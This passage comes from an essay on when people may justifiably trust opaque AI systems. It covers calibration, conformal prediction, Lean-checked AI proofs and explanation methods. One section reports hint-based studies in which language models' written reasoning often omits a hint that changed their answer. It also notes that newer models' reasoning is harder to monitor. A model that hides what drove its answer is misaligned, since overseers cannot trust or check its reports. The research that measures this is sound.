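An average can also hide the worst outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. They found that the newest models broke the rules much less often, and that severe violations were rare. But rare errors are hard to measure. In a test of 1,000 cases, system A, with its 0.1% error rate, has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of making no errors. American aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a rate nobody could confirm by counting accidents in test flights. For errors that rare, people need evidence about how the system works or how it behaves under deliberately extreme conditions, as well as a record of its successes.

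Weighting errors by the harm they cause works better for harmful errors than for absurd ones. It helps people choose which system to use, and it affects how much evidence they should want before acting. But the harm of being wrong about the murderer does not make the match any less likely to be correct. If Humphreys's point is that an error can reveal incompetence, a harmless but absurd error may matter more than a harmful one that was nearly right.

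### What remains of the challenge

Humphreys was right that a success rate leaves out important information. It doesn't measure how much harm the errors do, and it may barely change after an error that ought to change people's minds about the whole system. This is a serious objection to a reliabilist who only counts successes, but less so to one who asks how a system would perform across the cases it may encounter, since she can treat an absurd error as evidence about those cases.

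Withdrawing trust after any serious error, however, would be too strict. A system that makes one such error per 100,000 cases on average has a 63% chance of making at least one in its first 100,000. Under this rule, we would eventually stop trusting every fallible system that is used enough, and every experienced doctor. Durán suspects that Humphreys was asking for more certainty than any theory can give.

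Durán supports this with the example of BenevolentAI's system, which suggested baricitinib for COVID-19. He argues that the drug's risk to patients with weak immune systems doesn't make the system unreliable for everyone else. The conclusion is reasonable, but the example is weak. The system suggested that the drug might help against COVID-19, and the drug did help, so a harmful side effect in some patients doesn't make the suggestion false.

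His better point is that serious errors are a problem for every epistemology of algorithms, including those that rely on transparency. The Ariane 5 failure supports this. Engineers could read the software's code and had examined the group of variables that contained the fault. They knew how the conversion worked, but they missed the fault because they were wrong about the values it would receive.

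Readable code did help investigators find the faulty instruction after the accident. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced specific corrections: the calculation would stop after lift-off, a fault would no longer shut down the processor, and engineers would test the electronics on real trajectories. Developers can retrain a neural network after a serious error and check that it now gets that case right, but it is much harder to find out whether they have removed the fault or only one of its effects.

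## Checking a single output without explaining it

When the network marks an area of a scan, the radiologist can order a biopsy. The result shows whether that area is cancerous, but not how the network processed the scan. The biopsy is therefore evidence of whether a single output is right, rather than a success rate or an explanation.

A biopsy can check a model's diagnosis directly, but biopsies are slow and unpleasant. Engineers therefore look for evidence about single outputs that is easier to get, and most of what they have found is statistical. Mathematicians can check a result more directly, by having a computer verify the finished proof line by line.

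### Confidence scores and refusals

Many systems attach a probability to each answer. The system is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often it is right:

P(the answer is right | the stated probability is p) = p

If the network gives each of 1,000 marks an 80% chance of being cancer, about 800 of them should turn out to be cancers. If only 600 do, the hospital can read "80%" as 60% from then on, without changing the network or understanding it.

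Calibration alone doesn't make a program useful. Radiologists using AI in the Swedish trial found about six cancers per 1,000 women, so a program that gave every woman a 0.6% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless. Like an overall success rate, calibration can also hide differences between patients. A program's "80%" could be well calibrated overall even if the true figure were 35% for women with implants and 85% for everyone else.

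A system can also *abstain*, or decline to answer, when its confidence is low. Suppose the network reads 10,000 scans and makes 500 mistakes. It is confident about 8,000 of the scans and gets 80 of those wrong, and it gets 420 of the other 2,000 wrong. If it passes those 2,000 to a radiologist, it avoids 420 of its 500 mistakes and still handles four fifths of the scans. The 80 confident mistakes remain, and they may be the strangest ones. The image classifier that took a scooter for a parachute had been completely confident about other pictures of scooters, and a network's confidence is not guaranteed to drop when the input is unfamiliar.

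*Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* therefore proposes a different method, which searches the training data for examples close to the new input and checks how well they support the prediction. If they give too little support, the method reports that it can't establish reliability. It can measure closeness in the raw image or in the network's internal representation of it. Using the internal representation requires access to the network, but not an explanation of what the representation means.

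### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers and guarantees how often such ranges contain the truth. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower her blood pressure. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

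1. Divide the records of past patients into two sets.
2. Fit a model to the first set, using any method at all.
3. Have the model predict the outcome for each patient in the second set (the calibration set), and record the size of each error, |actual − predicted|.
4. Sort these errors. For a target of 1 − α and n calibration patients, let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The cut-off q is the k-th smallest error, or infinity if k is larger than n.
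5. For a new patient, report the range from (predicted − q) to (predicted + q).

With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg, the doctor tells the patient to expect a fall of 6 to 18 mmHg.

The guarantee assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the 99 calibration patients and the new patient were equally likely to turn up in any order. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case it is no bigger than the cut-off.

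This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds for an opaque network as well as for a straight line fitted to the data. It even holds for a terrible model, though the ranges would be too wide to be useful. But the assumption fails under distribution shift, for example if the calibration patients came from another hospital. It also fails if developers adjust the model after seeing its calibration errors. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan similarly warn that test sets tend to overstate the performance of a model chosen using them. They add that the usual statistical guarantees hold only before anyone draws the sample, so an unlucky sample can still mislead.

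For a yes-or-no question, the procedure gives a set of answers. The error becomes one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and the set contains every answer whose error would fall within the cut-off. A clear scan might get the set {cancer} and a doubtful one {cancer, no cancer}, which is a sort of abstention.

The 90% guarantee covers all the scans together, not the definite answers alone. A set that contains both answers can't be wrong, so if half the scans get such a set, the other half need to be right only 80% of the time for the total to reach 90%.

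### Ninety per cent of whom?

The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose the ranges contain the truth 95% of the time for four fifths of patients and 70% of the time for the rest. Then the overall coverage is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

and the method has kept its promise. In a harsher example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's statements are right 95% of the time overall but never right for patients under 25. (Such patients could make up at most a twentieth of the total.)

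A patient would rather have a guarantee for people exactly like her:

P(the range contains the truth | her features are x) ≥ 0.9, for every x

Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. The ranges would otherwise have infinite expected length, except for combinations of features common enough to recur exactly. If the features include precise measurements, no earlier patient had quite the same ones. Doctors normally assume that people with nearly the same measurements will have nearly the same outcomes, but a method without such assumptions has to allow for a sudden jump at exactly this patient's values. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), similar limits apply to inferring even the average or median outcome for people with given features.

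Perhaps it would be enough to have a 90% guarantee for every sizeable group, say every group that makes up at least a fifth of patients. A crude way to get this is to use ranges with a 98% guarantee for all patients. These ranges miss for at most 2% of patients, so even if every miss falls in one such group, they miss for at most 10% of that group. But 98% ranges can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method with the same guarantee for every such group can produce ranges that are meaningfully shorter on average.

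A guarantee for every group is demanding because it must cover even groups that no doctor would think of. The hospital can guarantee much more if it names a few groups in advance. For example, it can set a separate cut-off for women with implants, using only the model's errors on those women, which gives them their own 90% guarantee. If a patient belongs to several groups, the hospital can report the widest of the ranges. Barber and colleagues also consider groups of similar patients, defined by their distance from one another, and show that how much the ranges must widen depends on the complexity of the family of groups to be covered.

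Small groups remain a problem. With ten calibration scans from an older scanner, the cut-off for 90% is the largest of the ten errors, and with fewer than nine scans it is infinite. Choosing the groups also raises the generality problem again, and the method does not protect a group that nobody thought to name, such as women with a misleading metal marker.

### A proof that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, all from an unreleased model. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are to solve.

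The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. Each constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other, and the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, reproduces the abstract of the proof. The proof gives a quick way to turn any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into one of these puzzles. If the 3SAT instance has a solution, nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once (say 99%). If it has none, hardly any can (say 1%). Telling the two kinds of puzzle apart is therefore at least as hard as 3SAT, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which few experts believe.

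In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reported the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, could not read the paper without an AI's help. She described its central construction as "some alien craziness". Mathematicians could in principle survey the proof, but none of them had done so.

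They could already believe the theorem, though, because it came with a version in Lean, a language that makes every step of a proof explicit enough for a computer to check. A small program called the *kernel* does the checking. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything else, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". The kernel applies the same rules to a proof however a model found it.

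The model's success rate therefore hardly matters here. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced publishable results on roughly 9%. Someone who knew only that the model had attempted the Unique Games Conjecture would have had no good reason to believe it had succeeded. Three of the released papers, none of which had a Lean version, soon turned out to contain a sign error, and OpenAI withdrew them.

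### What people still have to trust

The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past nanoda, a second, independent kernel, because Kumar had used an old copy with an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. Lean's developers had a fix for their own bug within an hour of the report.

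De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people keep their checkers up to date. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more skeptical, and knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. That criticism is fair, but in this case an up-to-date checker would have rejected the proof, and getting a false proof past several kernels takes a different bug in each.

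The developers have since added four more kernels to Lean, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The consistency proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it, which looks a little circular. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also introduce errors, so Breitner made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. Durán and Formanek couldn't see where this chain of checks would end. Trust in the kernels rests partly on their record and on people's attempts to break them, much as a reliabilist would recommend. But people have to establish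 the reliability of a few small programs, which they can read, rather than that of each new model that writes proofs.

The more common danger is that the kernel has correctly checked a proof of the wrong theorem. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the theorem true but much easier to prove would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof.

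Sometimes the Lean code is correct but proves less than the paper does. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar audit of the 26 Lean files behind one website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. The auditors also checked which axioms each proof used, since a valid proof can still assume too much.

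A human therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, while the theorem itself takes about two. But the reading isn't always easy. For the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, the essential definitions alone take around 5,600 lines. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, also worries more about wrongly coded theorems than about bugs in Lean.

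Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, also point out that a correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. This matters a great deal to someone trying to learn from the paper, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

When people can check an output like this, the opacity of the model that produced it matters little to whether they should believe it. The Unique Games proof would be no better justified if OpenAI could explain every weight in its model. But checking a proof doesn't explain its ideas. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) responds to a common complaint that the released proofs give no insight. A mathematician who knows only that the kernel accepted a proof can't tell which of its ideas would help with the next problem. She needs to understand the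 proof for that, but she doesn't need to understand the model. Gasarch mentions that Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

### Which outputs people can check

Few outputs in medicine, law or science come with a Lean proof or anything as good, but many can be checked independently. If an AI system cites a judgment in a legal argument, a lawyer can check whether the judgment exists and supports the point. A second laboratory can repeat a DNA test. If a system suggests a drug, as BenevolentAI's did with baricitinib, researchers can run a trial. Grote and colleagues think that in scientific discovery it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis is really linked to the model that prompted it, as long as later work confirms it.

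Claims that something is present are often easier to check than claims that nothing is. To prove that 99% of the constraints in a puzzle can be satisfied at once, it is enough to list values that satisfy them, but there is no known short way to prove that no such values exist. Similarly, in breast screening, a biopsy can confirm that an area marked by the network is cancer, but no hospital would biopsy every woman whose scan was left unmarked. An unmarked scan is checked by waiting to see whether cancer appears in the next two years, and by then the check is too late to help her.

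Timing also limits the check on a sepsis warning. Doctors could wait to see whether the baby falls ill, but the warning is meant to let them act sooner. Nobody can check a climate forecast for 2100 until that year. Waiting doesn't fully settle whether a chemotherapy dose was right. Doctors can see how the patient does on the dose she got, and can often tell if it was badly wrong, but they can't see how she would have done on a different one.

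Forecasts about people are the hardest to check. If a parole board releases a man whose score gave him a 30% chance of reoffending, neither a new arrest nor a clean record would show that the score was wrong. The board can only check calibration, meaning whether about 30% of the people with such scores reoffend, and only among the people it released. If it keeps nearly everyone with a high score in prison, it will learn very little about whether high scores are accurate.

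## What explanations add in practice

A parole board that can't check a model's forecast could still ask for an explanation of it. The explanation might show that a prisoner's score depends on something irrelevant, which would give the board a reason to ignore the score without waiting to see what he does. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people in this way and have often found that they help less than expected.

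Researchers have tested several very different things under the name of explanation. Some models are simple enough for a person to read. For models that aren't, a separate tool can estimate afterwards which parts of the input led to the output. Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can also study what the components inside a network do.

### A simple model of one decision

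LIME explains a single output after the fact. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, so it runs the classifier many times but never looks inside. To explain why the network marked a breast scan, it would:

1. Divide the scan into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
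3. Run the network on every copy and record the probability of cancer it gives.
4. Find a weighted sum of a few patches (ten, say) that best predicts those probabilities.

Copies that are closer to the original scan count for more. If f(z) is the network's output for a copy *z* and g(z) is the weighted sum's prediction, LIME tries to make this total as small as possible:

sum over copies z of closeness(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

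Suppose the result is 0.1 + 0.7 × (metal marker visible) + 0.1 × (edge of the mass visible). The radiologist would learn that the network's answer depended mostly on a marker stuck to the woman's skin. The sum can be simple even if the network isn't, because it only has to approximate the network near this one scan. But it can only describe the effects of greying out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", which LIME couldn't explain because no patch is responsible for the label.

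Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It then mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students had seen explanations from LIME, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

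So an explanation can expose a shortcut, though this one was easy to recognize because everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. Nearly half the students had also thought of snow before they saw any explanation, because the ten pictures included a husky on snow and a wolf without it, both misclassified.

Another of their experiments makes a better case for explanation. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On a new collection of websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%), so anyone who chose by held-out accuracy would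 have picked the classifier that did worse on new data.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked online workers with no training in machine learning to read the explanations and strike out words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of less than four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites, which the workers had never seen. Testing the original classifier on the websites would have shown the developers that it was bad, but not which words to remove.

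### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Hospitals most need help from explanations in finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. Some of the training images contained a planted shortcut, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the model's answer to the one associated with the shortcut more than 85% of the time.

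The researchers tested tools that highlight important pixels, tools that find the most influential training images, and a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept chosen by the user. When they knew what the shortcut was, the highlighting tools and the concept method could detect the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur. To imitate a user who doesn't know what the shortcut is, they compared good and bad models' explanations of images without it. None of the tools could conclusively tell the models apart. The highlighting tools also falsely suggested that some models relied on a shortcut.

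Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped people who had no warning about possible shortcuts. Only the concept method helped those who had a warning, and only for visible shortcuts.

This means that if the network relies on metal markers and the radiologist looks at explanations for scans without markers, she may see nothing wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The explanations often contain information about the shortcut that people can't easily see but a computer might be able to use.

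### Clinicians with a biased model

The largest medical test is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA* in 2023. It involved 457 hospital clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) in 13 US states. They reviewed case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

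Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The researchers then gave everyone predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased model in three others. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of images. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
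| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but its best estimate is that explanations recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost because of the model's bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

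More recent evidence is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The gain from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant. The surgeons also completed the three conditions in that order, so even this small gain might be due to practice.

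Some studies report that explanations make clinicians more accurate. One is *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), but all the advice in that study was correct. Anything that made clinicians more willing to follow the advice, including a persuasive but meaningless explanation, would therefore have made them more accurate.

A better test would include meaningless explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, did this in ten cases by shuffling the reasons given for a recommended insulin dose without telling the doctors. If doctors follow a dose just as readily when the reasons are nonsense, the real reasons weren't helping them judge it. Ten cases are too few to settle much, but larger trials could copy the design.

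### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so every simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere.

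An explanation tool can also match a model's outputs for the wrong reason. In American data, criminal history is correlated with race. A tool could therefore predict a risk score fairly well from race, and report that a man's score is high because he is black, even if the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS depended on race.

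Rudin adds that if a tenth of explanations are wrong, nobody can trust them or the model. That standard is too strict, since it would also stop us from trusting any radiologist who is wrong a tenth of the time. The example about race raises a more serious problem, because checking how often the explanation predicts the model's output wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for a short list that makes few mistakes. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information.

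Short rules also give clerks less to get wrong. If they mistype 1% of entries at random, the share of 130-entry forms with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

A judge can also see at once that the rules don't factor in how serious the current crime is. COMPAS doesn't either, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

Rudin proposes that, for certain important decisions, nobody should use an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. This seems right for risk scores and other predictions from a table of facts. The proposal helps much less with images, where Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage, or with written medical cases like those on which Microsoft's system outscored physicians. In 2018, Rudin hadn't come across an important application that needed a fully opaque model, but nobody has a short list of rules that can do what these image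 and diagnostic systems do now.

Even when a readable model exists, its users may not benefit from reading it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people guessed the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. The simplest formula used two facts, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

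People who saw the simple formula were better at predicting the model's prices, but no more likely to follow the model when it was right. The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't.

In the other experiment, people had guessed every price before they saw the model, and the formula made no difference. It also made no difference when the researchers warned people that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the odd apartment. The participants weren't property experts, who might have done better. But a hospital could use both remedies with any model, by asking radiologists to record their own view first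 and flagging unusual scans.

Being able to read the formula greatly helped the researchers test the model, though it didn't help the people using it. The researchers noticed how much the formula added for a bathroom and invented an apartment that would make it fail, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model.

### Reasoning in words

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this explanation, but it may leave out what led to the answer.

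Researchers test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

faithfulness = switches where the reasoning admits the hint's influence / all switches due to the hint

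In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that this figure was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same method to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on who trained the model, and how, than on its size.

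The best of these figures are much higher than the earlier ones, but they should be interpreted with care. A keyword search found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress it, though final answers may also leave more out because they are shorter. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The result also depends on how admissions are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

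Written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete, because a reader can still spot a bad reason in it. But it may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, what it does write may omit more of what matters.

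### Looking at the neurons

The alternative is to look inside the model. A network consists largely of small units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the signals it receives and then influences later neurons. For years most researchers thought that individual neurons were a poor guide to what a network was doing. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual theory was that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so one neuron may represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts, and then had to ask whether that network was accurate.

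In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. He blames the confusing neurons mostly on quirks of older designs and on weak tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in newer designs of the same size trained on the same data. Cammarata presents his argument as a working hypothesis, but his colleagues soon added evidence from a language model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each word or part of a word raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

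Two other groups reached compatible conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found in January that neurons describe a model's workings as compactly as the features that a second network extracts. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

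If these findings hold up, researchers will often be able to do without the second network. But a network with understandable parts can still be opaque as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each word, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. A person could look up what any one of those neurons does but couldn't follow all of them through a single answer.

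Inspecting neurons can still reveal what testing a model's answers would miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. These models appear to have forgotten it because they do badly on questions about it. Inspecting the neurons suggested that most of the unlearning methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. If so, someone might be able to recover it. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that researchers had trained into models. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so.

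### Explaining the world

Scientists often want an explanation of what a model predicts rather than of the model itself. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, but a biologist may want to know why proteins fold as they do. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, quote two structural biologists who point out that AlphaFold 2 correctly predicts the shape of a haemoglobin chain while leaving out part of its cause, the iron-containing group that the chain needs to take that shape.

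A full account of AlphaFold's weights might not supply that cause either. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that understanding is usually prevented by a lack of evidence connecting the model with the world, not by the model's opacity. García Carrillo (2026), in *Desde la caja negra a la comprensión*, builds on this and gives explanation tools a modest role. If a network classifies ultrasound images accurately but uses patterns unknown to doctors, a tool could point to the part of the image that matters. Researchers could then use what they know of the disease to decide what evidence to collect to test whether the pattern is connected to it.

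### Why explanations need assurance too

To check whether an explanation is accurate, researchers must already know the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten words per review, and it found more than 90% of those words on average. Adebayo and colleagues planted the shortcuts, and Young planted the hints. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to see what changed. These tests provide assurance for the explanation method instead of the model.

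A radiologist who believes an explanation because a tool such as LIME produced it is relying on the tool's record, and Durán and Jongsma's regress argument is right to that extent. Relying on that record has the same weaknesses as other assurance. LIME's success with reviews of books and DVDs is weak evidence that it would work on breast scans. LIME also chooses its altered copies of the input at random, so it can give different explanations of the same output on different runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

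Rudin's rules avoid part of the problem, because anyone can see what they do. But reading them doesn't show whether 19-year-old men really are likely to be arrested. Rudin needed the records from Broward County to find that out.

However, even an unreliable explanation can be useful to a tester. If LIME wrongly indicates that the network relies on metal markers, the hospital can discover the mistake in an afternoon by testing the network on scans with the markers erased.

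A refused loan applicant, by contrast, is owed the real reasons, and a plausible but false explanation could lead her to argue the wrong point in her appeal. The radiologist could use a true explanation to discount a mark that came from a metal marker. But the clinicians in the *JAMA* trial saw much the same kind of explanation, and most of the harm from the biased model remained.

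## How much assurance is enough, and for whom

The *JAMA* trial suggests that how much good or harm a system does depends partly on how its users interpret its output. Schmidt and Blatt think computational reliabilism has neglected this. They accept that people can sometimes be justified in believing an opaque system, but they object that Durán and Formanek treated reliability as a property of the computation alone and never discussed how high it has to be. Schmidt and Blatt think reliability belongs to the person and the system together, and that the required level rises with the moral stakes. Most people can't judge whether a system reaches that level, so they have to rely on certifiers.

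### The person and the system together

The rescue robot in Schmidt and Blatt's example recognises objects and labels them on the operator's screen. If a label reads "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that, beyond reasonable doubt, the robot is facing a door. Someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious, because the percentage is only the software's score.

Suppose the label appears 100 times and is right 90 times. The novice believes it every time, so 90% of her beliefs are true. The expert knows that the software confuses doors with tall cupboards in poor light, so she suspends judgement in 15 doubtful cases, and the label is wrong in nine of them. Of the 85 beliefs she forms, 84 (99%) are true. The software performed identically for both, but if justification requires a success rate of 95%, only the expert's beliefs are justified.

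The expert needed to know where the software goes wrong, but she didn't need an explanation of any particular label. The robot also draws a map of radiation, and not knowing where the map goes wrong would be more dangerous. The map currently works for radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. Gamma rays can also keep alpha or beta radiation from showing up on the map. A police officer who doesn't know this could see no radiation on the map and conclude that a room is safe.

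A police force can't learn what it wants to know by testing the software alone. Schmidt and Blatt want certification to cover the operators' training as well. Including operators brings back the generality problem, since each has her own success rate and nobody can test them all in all conditions. Grouping operators by training is a workable compromise, though a trained operator who has been awake for twenty hours may do no better than a novice.

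### How sure is sure enough

Schmidt and Blatt base their claim about stakes on a well-known pair of cases. A woman wants to pay in a cheque on a Friday afternoon, sees a long queue, and remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays. If a late payment would mean a small fine, most of us would say she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If a late payment would be disastrous, we might say she doesn't know and ought to check the opening hours, although her evidence is the same. Philosophers use the term "pragmatic encroachment" for the idea that what a person knows or justifiably believes depends partly on practical matters.

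If encroachment is real, a success rate that justifies belief in a film recommendation may be too low to justify belief in a radiation map. Schmidt and Blatt add that higher stakes also require more elaborate reasons for trusting the system, which strengthens Durán and Formanek's 2018 demand for reasons.

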